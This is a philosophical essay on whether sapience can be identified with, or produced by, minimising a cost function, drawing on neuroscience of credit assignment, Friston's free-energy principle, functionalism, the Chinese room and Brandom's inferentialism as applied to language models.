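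*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) lists three standard objections to the idea that the brain uses backpropagation. First, a synapse has no obvious access to the strength of another synapse further along. Second, the error signal depends on distant parts of the network and isn't available at the synapse. Third, real neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, which have no well-defined slope. Researchers have proposed learning rules that avoid some of these difficulties, but these rules usually have drawbacks, such as worse performance or trouble with large networks.

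*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026) argues that, since a sceptical 1989 article by Francis Crick, scientists have believed for too long that backpropagation is incompatible with biology. It points out that no rival has displaced gradient descent in the leading AI models. That is weak evidence about brains, because evolution may have found a method that works well in living tissue and badly on computer chips. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) respond more directly in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, with a model of the cortex in which some neurons represent things and others carry errors. Their model shows how a cortex could backpropagate errors, but it doesn't show that real ones do.

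Other parts of the brain may use other methods. Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, mapped the wiring of a brain region that songbirds use to learn to sing. The wiring matched a model in which the bird varies the activity of its neurons and keeps the variations that turn out well. This method is closer to trial and error than to backpropagation.

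In an experiment on mice, Francioni, Tang and colleagues chose two groups of four or five neurons in each animal (*Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, 2025). The difference between the groups' activity rotated a striped pattern on a screen, and the mouse got a reward when the pattern reached a target angle. Because the researchers had set up this link, they knew whether more activity in a given neuron would help or hurt the mouse's performance. Nobody knows this for a person learning the piano, as Francioni told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences.

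The team compared activity in each neuron's outer branches, where feedback is thought to arrive, with activity near its cell body. When the pattern turned towards the target, the signals in the branches were relatively strong in the helpful neurons and weak in the unhelpful ones, and the reverse held when it turned away. A broadcast signal would have pushed both groups the same way. The researchers then activated other cells that inhibit these branches. The opposing signals disappeared, and the mice failed to learn the task.

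So at least one part of the cortex seems to receive feedback that differs from neuron to neuron, as Marblestone and colleagues' first claim requires. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas classical backpropagation uses the error itself. Francioni and colleagues also leave open how much the signals change synapses rather than help with the current task. Because the researchers decided what counted as success, the experiment provides little evidence about whether brains specify their own costs.

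Even if both claims are true, sapience can't consist in having this mechanism, because mice have it too. A defender of the identity claim would need to name costs that only sapient creatures minimise. Marblestone and colleagues come closest when they suggest that internal costs could train a developing brain to use its memory well and organise its actions. But a cost that trains a brain region need not be the person's goal. Willa may have learned to read faces because part of her brain kept reducing its errors, but when she talks to her children, she is trying to save their relationship. The many-costs view supports the origin claim well, provided the learning takes place inside a structure that evolution has prepared.

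### Friston's free energy

Friston's theory begins with surprise in a technical sense, minus the logarithm of the probability that an agent's model of the world gives to what it observes. This is the same formula as the cost of a token in a language model. Surprise is usually too hard to calculate, because the agent would have to consider every hidden cause that might have produced the observation. Free energy is easier to calculate and is never lower than surprise. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* writes it as a sum of two parts:

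F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here o is the observation, s is the hidden state of the world, and q(s) is what the agent believes about it. p(s|o) is what the agent ought to believe, given its model and the observation. D is the divergence between q(s) and p(s|o), which is zero when they match. The last term is the surprise.

Suppose you wake up thinking there is a 0.5 probability that it rained in the night, and you find a wet umbrella in the hall. The probability of a wet umbrella is 0.8 if it rained and 0.2 if it didn't. The overall probability of finding one was therefore 0.5, and the surprise is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it rained is now 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8.

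| Your belief that it rained | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

An even guess, which ignores the umbrella, has a free energy of 0.92. The correct belief lowers it to 0.69, which is exactly the surprise. Being certain that it rained also gives 0.92, so minimising free energy discourages overconfidence, but only relative to the model. If your family leaves wet umbrellas in the hall after watering the garden, 0.8 is the wrong answer, and you can't detect the error from the formula.

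No change of belief can lower the figure below 0.69, but action can change what you observe next. Friston treats preferences as expectations. An animal's model gives a high probability to being warm and fed, so hunger is surprising and eating reduces the surprise. The agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy, which accounts for both the outcomes it prefers and the information it might gain. For example, a hungry person who opens the fridge may find food or learn that there is none.

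In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) claim that quite simple networks can plan in this way. Their simulated agent sees the nearby part of a maze and moves up, down, left or right. A delayed signal then strengthens the connections behind decisions that turned out well and weakens those behind decisions that turned out badly. The agent learns to reach the goal, but this is planning only in a weak sense. Someone who avoids a street after getting stuck there once has learned from a past decision, but may never have compared two routes in advance.

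*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents its authors' disagreements as a conversation. In it, Friston suggests that a social agent's model of the world must include other people, their models of the agent, and so on until the brain runs out of capacity. He thinks the same limit applies to a person's model of herself. He predicts that within a few years free energy alone will explain planning, understanding other minds and self-awareness, and says that if it doesn't, he "will be surprised and will search for a better model". The maze agent is a small step towards explaining planning and has no bearing on self-awareness.

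The theory's vocabulary can make it seem to explain more than it does. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) say in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that the theory can be used to simulate the "sentient behaviour of a particle, person, artefact or agent". If a particle can behave sentiently, "sentient" no longer means able to feel, and we can learn nothing about sapience from sentience in this sense.

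### The dark room

The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who objects that if living things minimised surprise, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. He concludes that perception and action must be for something more than reducing surprise.

Friston replies that surprise depends on the agent's model, so a dark room can surprise some creatures even though it has little variety in it. If a person's model gives total darkness a probability of 0.01, being in the dark has a surprise of 4.6. For a cave animal whose model gives it a probability of 0.99, the surprise is 0.01. To minimise surprise, the person should leave and the cave animal should stay. Friston compares the person to someone who arrives for a football match and finds the ground empty.

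This answers the objection as Godfrey-Smith states it, but the explanation now depends mostly on the agent's model. Chris Thornton, the information theorist in the conversation, says that if agents can have any model, the theory is true by definition, and if they have none, it predicts that they will all go to the dark room. He imagines four robots that film a football match. All of them minimise surprise, but they calculate probabilities differently, so they respond differently when a patch of pink appears in the picture. The first robot moves around to get a sharper view of the patch and crashes into a barrier. The second expects pictures to consist of blobs, so it does nothing. The third dislikes plain colour and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth knows about football, recognises the patch as an elephant on the pitch, and flees.

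The philosopher Andy Clark replies that natural selection would soon remove robots with useless models. Friston goes further, saying that each environment has one best model, the one with the lowest free energy. Clark doubts this, because many species live in the same wood, each adapted to it in its own way. He considers it an empirical question how much of the human mind free energy explains directly, and how much comes from the accidents of evolution, learning and culture.

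Clark's doubt is more serious for sapience than for woodland animals. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* discusses another reply to the dark-room problem, that agents leave the room because they are optimistic about what they will find outside. But an agent who sought out the dark room could have been optimistic about that too. The same problem applies to expectations in general. A hermit who expects a life of silence and an explorer who expects a life of travel can both minimise free energy, and the theory provides no way to judge whether either of them chose well.

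### A cost for a cup of coffee

If we know the rule for how something changes, we can often easily find a cost that it minimises. Suppose a cup of coffee cools each minute by a tenth of the difference between its temperature T and the room's 20 degrees. Integrating that rule gives the cost 0.05 × (T − 20)². The slope of this cost is 0.1 × (T − 20), so the coffee cools exactly as if it were doing gradient descent, but the cost contains no information about the coffee that wasn't already in the rule.

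Not all motion can be described as steadily lowering a cost. A frictionless pendulum keeps returning to the same position and speed, so no cost that depends only on these could fall throughout its swing. But the free-energy principle covers more than steady descent, because Friston and colleagues split a system's motion into a part that reduces surprise and a part that circulates without changing it. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) states that any self-organising system "can be construed as" minimising free energy if it is statistically separable from its surroundings and maintains a steady state. According to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), researchers have used the principle to argue that even bacteria and plants perform inference by minimising free energy.

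Friston and colleagues accept much of this. They call the principle "(almost) tautological", and say that as mathematics it can't be falsified. They compare it to the principle of least action. Nobody can learn how to throw a ball from that principle, but a researcher who fills in the details can use it to simulate the ball's flight. In their view, the testable part is the specific model a researcher attributes to a particular creature.

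Isomura's work with Friston shows how describing neurons as minimising a cost might be more informative than describing coffee that way. They start from a standard equation for how the activity of neurons changes and integrate it to recover a cost, as with the coffee. They assume that the network's activity and its synapses both descend this cost, and haven't shown that real neurons do this. But *Neurons are potential statisticians* explains that the slope of the cost with respect to the synapses gives a well-known learning rule, by which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together. Biologists already had reason to believe this rule, and the cost that yields it was derived from the equation for activity. The cost could also predict how a simulated network would learn a new maze, without any recordings of the network's activity there. Similar success in predicting how living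 brains learn would be real evidence for the theory.

Even if human brains minimise free energy, doing so wouldn't be the same thing as sapience. Isomura and colleagues appeal to the complete class theorem, which implies that any network that minimises a cost can be viewed as reasoning by Bayes' rule from some prior beliefs. Those beliefs needn't be good ones. In *Reverse engineering neural networks to characterise their cost functions*, Isomura and Friston say that a network minimises free energy under "optimal or sub-optimal prior beliefs". A gambler who is sure that red must follow a long run of black may reason perfectly well from that belief and bet his house on red, while a wiser person keeps her money. On this theory both of them minimise free energy, and the difference lies in their models of the roulette wheel.

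A defender could answer that sapience consists in minimising free energy with the right kind of model, one that includes other people's points of view and the limits of one's own knowledge. This makes the identity claim much more plausible, because it could exclude a plant or a roulette addict. But it distinguishes sapient creatures by how their models are organised, not by the minimising, which plants also do.

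## The functionalist view that what training builds matters more than the score

Functionalists think that organisation, which separates a wise person from a roulette addict, also defines mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), they hold that something is a thought, a desire or a pain because of its role in a larger system, whatever it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) compares mental states to mousetraps. Anything that traps or kills mice is arguably a mousetrap, and if the essential function of memory is to store information for later use, anything with that function in a suitable system is a memory. If sapience is also defined by its function, whether a machine has it depends on what training has built inside the machine, and the score matters only as a means of building it.

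### A belief defined by what it does

Dark clouds or a gloomy forecast tend to make people believe that it is about to rain. That belief tends to cause others, such as that the washing will get wet. Combined with a desire to stay dry, it also tends to make people fetch an umbrella, but no particular behaviour follows from the belief alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gene, who expects rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The philosopher Ned Block makes the similar point that the same motions could be throwing or, with a different mental cause, a dance to shake off ants. Behaviourists couldn't handle such cases, and functionalists responded by defining each mental state partly by its relations to other mental states.

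This looks circular, since it explains belief by desire and desire by belief. The philosopher David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, avoided the circle by replacing the mental terms with variables and defining them all at once:

∃x ∃y (dark clouds tend to cause x, past soakings tend to cause y, and x and y together tend to cause fetching an umbrella)

The symbol ∃ means "there is". According to this toy theory, anyone with two states that fit the pattern believes that rain is coming and wants to stay dry. A usable theory would need many more clauses, since a simple umbrella-fetching machine could satisfy this one, but none of them would need to mention neurons. If states of a silicon chip stood in the same relations, the chip would have the same belief.

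Functionalists disagree about which functional roles define a mental state. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam identified mental states with the states in a computer's table of instructions, which specifies the machine's action and next state for each input. Analytic functionalists include only what everybody knows about the mind, while psychofunctionalists add what experiments discover. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) shows why the choice matters for machines, using the example of the discomfort people usually feel when evidence contradicts their beliefs. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a machine that calmly changes its answer never had a belief. A much looser definition, covering anything that chooses its behaviour to suit the context, would count chess computers as having beliefs.

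Functionalism is a theory of mental states, so applying it to sapience takes a further step. A functionalist could treat intellectual humility as a state that tends to arise from gaps in one's evidence and to lead to checking, asking or deferring. Daphne is in that state when she consults her junior colleague. If every capacity on the working list has such a role, a sapient creature is one in which all the roles are filled and properly connected.

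### Perfect scores and different insides

A role definition of this kind identifies a state by what causes it and what it causes, not by how the system came to have it, so the state could come from evolution, schooling or gradient descent. Functionalism therefore removes one objection to the origin claim, namely that nothing made by lowering a score could be sapient, but it does not guarantee that lowering a score will build the right organisation.

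Functionalism doesn't support the identity claim either. Suppose a developer trains two models on the hundred sums of two single digits. One model learns to count up from the first number, and the other stores the hundred answers. Both reach a loss of zero, but only the first can work out 27 + 48, because the second has no stored answer for it. The score therefore isn't what makes the first model able to add. A low loss also isn't necessary for sapience. Daphne would probably be worse than a language model at guessing the next word of a random web page, but that wouldn't be a reason to doubt her judgement.

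A functionalist can still accept the identity claim by arguing that these roles are a form of minimising, as someone sympathetic to Friston might. But that takes a separate argument, since the definition of a role doesn't require it to be a form of minimising.

### "It only predicts the next token"

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe the redescription fallacy, which is concluding that a system lacks some capacity because it can be described in less impressive terms. A common example is the argument that language models only predict the next token, because that is what developers trained them to do, and so can't reason or understand. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is just neurons firing.

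The argument becomes valid if the critic can show that a system of the kind described can't have the capacity. Saying that the system "only" minimises a cost function doesn't show this, but sometimes there is evidence that does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, mention mathematical proofs that a given network design can't perform some computations. They also find two mistakes in the usual argument. It ignores the later training that optimises models for things other than prediction, and it treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The second objection applies even to a model that has had no later training.

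Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, make much the same complaint about what they call "just an X" scepticism. Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is just a basketball player. They also consider a stronger argument, in which the sceptic adds that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They reply that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has admitted that the model understands. If it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed the conclusion.

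This reply is too quick, because a sceptic can describe the evidence neutrally, as strings of text, and ask what best explains them. That approach works well on Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes how it searched each sentence for ranked keywords, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" drew a stock response about fathers. Two hundred lines of code account for every response, and nothing in them plays the role of a belief about anyone's father. "It predicts the next token" is a weaker explanation, because it fits a correct proof, a botched proof and a soup recipe equally well.

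Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, regard next-token prediction as a method of acquiring a language, which implies nothing about how a system will use the language. They explain the method with a tool from the theory of formal languages. Suppose the whole training text, L, consists of "cats purr", "cats sleep" and "dogs sleep". The derivative of L with respect to "sleep" is the set of everything that can come before that word:

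∂L (sleep) = {cats, dogs}

Each training example pairs a member of such a set with the word that follows it, such as "cats" with "sleep". A model that does well on these examples has learned something about which strings belong to the language. Gomes and Shyam add that this skill poorly predicts a model's performance on tests of reasoning. A low next-token loss is therefore good evidence that a model has acquired a language, but much weaker evidence that it can think in that language.

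### Play-Doh, WD-40 and genes

Instead of calling a language model a token predictor, critics who want the least flattering description could say that it only multiplies and adds numbers. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, think the reason to stop at prediction is that training adjusted the model's numbers to improve prediction. But later training adjusted them again to produce good answers and useful advice, so by the same standard the finished model answers questions and gives advice.

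Grzankowski, Downes and Forber draw a comparison with Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started to play with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers don't seem to have changed the basic product for that purpose, so Grzankowski et al. classify it as only a water displacer.

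This argument uses "function" to mean a purpose, whereas functionalists mean a causal role. WD-40 will loosen a stiff hinge whatever its makers intended it for. Likewise, training can make giving advice a model's purpose without making the advice any good, and a model might come to understand something that nobody trained it to understand. The argument shows that "next-token predictor" is an incomplete description of a model's purpose, but it doesn't establish which capacities the model has.

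Their other argument is about explanation. One language model might be trained to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone can't explain why the first can answer questions about pitchers in the 1970s but is little help with whisking an egg. A defender of the explanation claim can fairly reply that the cost depends on the training text. Losses measured on baseball reports and on recipes are different functions of the weights, and that difference explains a good deal.

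Grzankowski, Downes and Forber extend the argument with a comparison to biology. On the gene's-eye view of evolution, selection acts only on genes. They prefer David Hull's distinction between replicators, such as genes, which get copied, and interactors, such as organisms, whose interactions with the world determine which genes get copied. A biologist who studied only the copying would miss how genes have to work together in a body. Similarly, a language model produces text one token at a time, but its choice of token depends on learned relations across the whole passage. Their opponent, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" about these models and finds it remarkable that it suffices for solving new reasoning problems. He can be right about how a model produces text even if explaining why it produced a particular text requires knowing what the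 model has learned.

### Arguments from causal history

The complaint about next-token prediction is one of a family of arguments that use a system's causal history to explain away its apparent mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues sort these arguments by whether they make a mental explanation unnecessary or rule it out, and by whether they are based on how the model was trained or on how it works.

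| Appeal to | Mental explanation unnecessary | Mental explanation ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It reports experiences because it learned from human reports of experience | It can't understand language because it never had to work out what a speaker meant |
| Workings | It predicts tokens, so its assertions need no beliefs behind them | It can't feel pain because pain requires a body, and it only multiplies matrices |

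A critic who wants to show that a mental explanation is unnecessary needs a rival explanation that competes with it and is better. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues doubt that most of the rivals compete. A neuroscientist and a friend can explain the same remark in different ways, and both can be right. Training on prediction doesn't compete with reasoning either, because predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small reasoning task. A model might or might not learn to do it by reasoning, and the training objective doesn't determine which.

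Where the explanations do compete, the critic usually appeals to simplicity, but a simpler explanation may also be less informative. In the Sally-Anne task, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out, and the model is asked where Sally will look for it. If the model answers correctly because it can track what other people believe, it should also pass other tests of that ability. If we know only that it learned to predict text, we can't say whether it will. A critic may predict that the model will fail when the story is changed slightly, but that prediction comes from the hypothesis that the model matches superficial patterns, which a model trained on prediction may or may not do.

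Arguments that rule out a mental explanation have a different weakness. The critic must show both that understanding requires a certain history and that the model lacks it. The second point is hard to prove because training on human preferences may well teach a model something about what people want and mean. Cognitive scientists still dispute whether a mind needs a body.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues concede that the training history plausibly does compete with the mental explanation in one case, when a model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences produces similar descriptions. It would produce them whether or not it had experiences. This matters for sapience too. A model that learned from people who write "I may be wrong about this" will write it as well, so the sentence is weak evidence of humility. Better evidence would be that the model expresses doubt when it is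 likely to be wrong and then checks its answer.

They conclude only that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to language models in a lean sense, in which a belief is an internal state with the right content and causal role. They are more cautious about consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency, which may require a more integrated mind. Much of the working list belongs to this second group. Even lean beliefs face a doubt unrelated to history. Millière and Buckner report that models' answers can change with the wording of the prompt, and a state that disappears when someone rephrases the question is a poor candidate for a belief.

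### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument that the right program is not enough for a mind. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back excellent answers in Chinese. He still understands no Chinese. A computer running a program does the same thing, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be sufficient for understanding.

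Searle's argument applies whether a programmer wrote the rules or gradient descent found them, because the weights of a trained network could serve as the rule book. If Searle is right, the origin claim fails for ordinary computers, however low the loss. He thought that brains have causal powers that produce understanding, and that simulating those powers doesn't produce understanding, just as simulating a storm doesn't make anyone wet.

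The usual reply is that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that the English speaker's failure to understand Chinese is no evidence about whether the other system understands it. At this point both sides mostly rely on what they already believed about such systems.

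The picture of a man with a book also hides the scale of the task. Suppose the rules came from a language model with 100 billion weights, each used in one multiplication and one addition per token. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Intuitions about what such a process lacks are weak evidence. That weakens Searle's case, but it doesn't show that the process understands.

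The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tell a similar story about an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies, but it has never seen anything they talk about, so Bender and Koller deny that it could grasp what the words mean. Gomes and Shyam ask how the octopus's access to the surface differs from our access to viruses or quarks, which nobody perceives directly. Kepler worked out the planets' orbits from Tycho Brahe's observations, and Newton used Kepler's laws as evidence without repeating those observations. Gomes and Shyam think that with enough reports of enough kinds, the octopus might come to know what was happening on the surface. They exclude practical knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which is a large exclusion for an account of wisdom because knowing how to comfort a grieving friend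 may be more like knowing how to cycle than like knowing the melting point of lead.

Cappelen and Dever would rather ignore both stories. They are not functionalists, and they argue that conversation is evidence of a mind, not that it constitutes one. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the mere possibility that he is innocent doesn't clear him. In their view, billions of real exchanges with ChatGPT outweigh a few theorists' reactions to a strange story. But a billion impressions aren't a billion independent pieces of evidence if the same fluency produces them all. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to ELIZA, a far simpler program.

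### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's own thought experiment from 1981 separates behaviour from organisation more clearly. A large team of programmers lists every possible conversation up to a certain length and keeps those in which one side's replies are all sensible. At each turn, a machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives the next line. It could discuss grief or geometry as well as anyone, but it only looks things up. If each word had only ten sensible successors, hundred-word conversations would require 10¹⁰⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle.

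Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, but he doesn't require that processing to be like ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call friendly Martians unintelligent because they reasoned by quite different mechanisms. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects his argument on the ground that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. On that view, the example gives no reason to consider anything beyond behaviour.

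Most functionalists can accept Block's verdict, because the machine has no states that change in response to evidence and combine with desires to produce action. It works like the table of sums, but is vastly larger. The example is a warning to anyone who trains a model on ratings of its conversation, since this machine could get top marks from every rater.

Block also meant to challenge functionalists. He imagines a body operated by a network of tiny people who simulate the organisation of a human mind, and he doubts that the result would have a mind. The lookup machine shows that inner differences can matter even when they don't affect behaviour, which rules out the answer functionalists had been inclined to give. A better answer is that the tiny people reproduce the right organisation and the lookup table doesn't. This probably won't convince anyone who finds it incredible that the crowd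 could think.

Real language models are not lookup machines of this sort. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some passages word for word, but they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data, and they can memorise only a limited amount. It is harder to determine how much of their success comes from blending familiar examples, and doing so requires experiments on what the networks contain.

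### When history decides what a thought is about

Some philosophers think history matters because it determines what a mental state is about. Suppose a frog's brain enters a certain state when a fly goes past, and sometimes when a bee does. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and the frog is never mistaken. To allow for mistakes, many theorists appeal to what the state is supposed to do. If evolution selected the state because it helped frogs catch flies, it is about flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake.

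On these theories, two systems with the same organisation can differ in what they think about, or in whether they think about anything. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact duplicate of him. A functionalist will usually say the duplicate has beliefs, while a strict selection theorist will say it has none, because nothing selected its states for any purpose.

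Functionalists also have trouble explaining what beliefs are about. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical structure. A person there and a person here could reason identically, but many philosophers think their beliefs would be about different liquids. Some functionalists respond that a belief's role includes its connections to things outside the body, so a belief about water must be connected to water in the right way. The content of a belief then depends on the environment, but not necessarily on the past.

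Selection theories make the training objective important again for language models. Patrick Butlin doubts that next-token prediction could give a model's states the function of representing the world, since it selects them for predicting text. If a model's training pages mostly named Sydney as Australia's capital, the state that produced "Sydney" would be fulfilling its function, so a selection theorist could find no error. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reply that later training on human preferences selects states partly for factual accuracy, so once raters mark "Sydney" down as false, the state that produces it is malfunctioning.

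The functionalist reply works only to the extent that raters reward truth. If the raters share a mistake, training selects for agreeing with them, and it is then unclear whether the model's states are about the world or about what pleases people. In mathematics, training can avoid this problem by using a program to check answers, but no such program exists for most questions that call for wisdom.

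A selection theorist also can't dismiss a training history just because it involved a score. Cappelen and Dever point out that evolution, too, keeps or discards features according to a standard of success. They call it "unacceptably anthropocentric" to let evolution's feedback create aims but not the feedback in training. If they are right, the history that critics cite against language models may be what gives the models' states their content. Suppose randomly generated numbers happened to match a trained model's weights exactly. A model that used them would give the same advice, and a functionalist who defined functional roles without reference to history would credit it with the same understanding. A strict selection theorist would say that only the trained model was thinking about anything, and would need to know what its training had rewarded to say what it was thinking about.

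## The view that sapience means answering to reasons

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars looked to other people for what makes a thought mistaken, rather than to the past as selection theorists do. He thought that to say someone knows something is to place her claim in the "logical space of reasons", the practice of justifying what one says and being answerable for it. Robert Brandom developed this idea into the theory that sapient creatures are those that make claims others can hold them to. If he is right, a good score alone cannot make a system sapient, because a system could perform well without answering to anyone. Yet some philosophers who accept much of Brandom's theory think that language models could be sapient.

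### Calling a ball red

Suppose Ana looks into a shop window and tells Ben that the ball there is red. On Brandom's account, she has committed herself to that claim and also to the ball's being coloured, whether or not she thinks of this. She has also ruled out its being green all over. Brandom holds that these inferences give the word "red" its meaning, which is why philosophers call his theory inferentialism.

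Whether Ana is entitled to her claim depends on whether she can back it up. Brandom describes conversation as scorekeeping, in which each person keeps track of what everyone is committed and entitled to.

| What happens | Ana's commitments | Is she entitled to them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says the ball is red | Red, coloured, not green | Yes, because she has looked |
| Ben points out that the window has red lighting | The same | No, until she can answer him |
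| The shopkeeper takes the ball into daylight, where it still looks red | The same | Yes |

If the ball had looked white in daylight, Ana ought to have withdrawn her claim. Someone who says a ball is both red all over and green all over is committed to both claims and entitled to neither. A person's commitments can also go beyond anything she would think of saying. If Ben knows that the ball is the one Carl lost, he will count Ana as committed to Carl's ball being red, even though she has never heard of Carl.

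Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use one of Brandom's examples to show how meaning involves "ought". Nothing can be wholly copper and wholly aluminium. A person can still claim that something is both, but she ought not to. So on this theory, we can't describe what "copper" means without describing what people who use the word ought to accept and reject.

Brandom contrasts Ana with a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be more reliable than Ana, and a thermostat responds to cold just as reliably. But the parrot draws no conclusions from its squawk, and nobody could ask it for a justification. Brandom says it is "labelling, not describing" what it sees. We can learn from the parrot as we learn from a photocell, because its squawks correlate with red things. Ana also gives us a claim that we can use as a premise in our own reasoning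 and challenge her on if it misleads us.

Another of his examples is a two-year-old who confidently announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child can't really mean it, because the child doesn't understand what follows from it, including what to do.

Sapience comes in degrees on this account. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) illustrates Brandom's "rational beings" with a job offer. Before signing, a rational being might consider that she would earn money and have to get up at six every weekday. "Logical beings" are a level higher because they also have the vocabulary to put such connections into words. She has to be able to say, "If I sign, I'll have to get up at six," before a friend can correct her by replying that the office lets people start at ten. This exchange is closer to responsiveness to reasons, as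 the working list describes it, than silently choosing the option with the higher expected reward.

### Rules and regularities

The case against cost functions comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. He imagines a pupil who has learned to write the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is carrying on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, and 4 after that", so we can't tell from his past behaviour which rule he should have been following.

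If the rule were whatever the pupil tends to do over his whole life, then 1004 would be correct, because he tends to write it, and he could never make a systematic mistake. Brandom calls the theory that following a rule is just behaving regularly "regularism", and he rejects it for this reason. He also rejects the opposite theory, that we follow a rule by consulting an explicit statement of it, because the pupil would then need a further rule to interpret "add 2", another to interpret that one, and so on without end. Brandom concludes that rules must begin in practice, with people treating what someone does as right or wrong before anybody writes a rule down.

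A language model's loss measures a regularity. Suppose its training text contains many discussions of this argument: all roses are flowers, some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly might all be poppies. If 70% of writers nevertheless accept the argument, and the model gives acceptance a probability of p, its average loss at that point is:

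−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. A model that gave acceptance a probability of only 0.01 would be far better at logic, and its loss would be 3.23. The full argument against cost functions then runs as follows:

1. Training with a loss changes what a system tends to do.
2. What a system tends to do does not determine what it would be correct for it to do.
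3. A system is bound by a norm only if some things would be correct for it to do and others incorrect, whatever it tends to do.
4. So lowering a loss cannot by itself make a system bound by a norm.

This argument applies even to a model that isn't trained to imitate people and is rewarded only when a program judges its logic correct. If the program had a bug and accepted the argument about roses, a model with a perfect score would accept it too, and would still be wrong. Correctness can't be the same thing as reward, because we use correctness to judge whether the reward is right.

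I find no fault in the argument, but its conclusion depends heavily on the words "by itself".

Growing up also changes what a child tends to do, and no pattern in her brain makes her bound by the rules of addition either. The argument counts against the identity claim, because being answerable to reasons can't be the same thing as having a low loss. It also limits the explanation claim, since we could use the cost to predict that a model will accept the argument about roses, but not to show that it shouldn't. It doesn't rule out the origin claim, because training might still build a system that comes under norms in some other way, as children do.

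The 2026 article "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" goes further and concludes that today's language models don't understand language at all. Sambrotta (2026) agrees in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. In his view, the models conform to patterns of inference without grasping why the patterns matter. They learn which words tend to follow which, and he thinks no amount of such learning constitutes following a norm.

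This needs more than the case against regularism. Brandom's argument is about what norms are and doesn't identify who is bound by them. Sambrotta's description of what the models have learned mostly describes how they learned it. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) agree that meaning depends on the role a concept plays, but they locate that role in the relations between a system's internal states. They argue that we would have to examine those states to find the role, because we can't infer it from a model's training data and objective.

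### Who answers for a machine?

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't make claims, and their argument doesn't rely on how models learn. Making a claim is something a person does, and she is responsible for it as she is for her other acts. Most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that machines can't be responsible for what they do. If both points are right, their conclusion follows. They compare AI outputs to a parrot's squawks, which may correlate with the facts but don't describe them.

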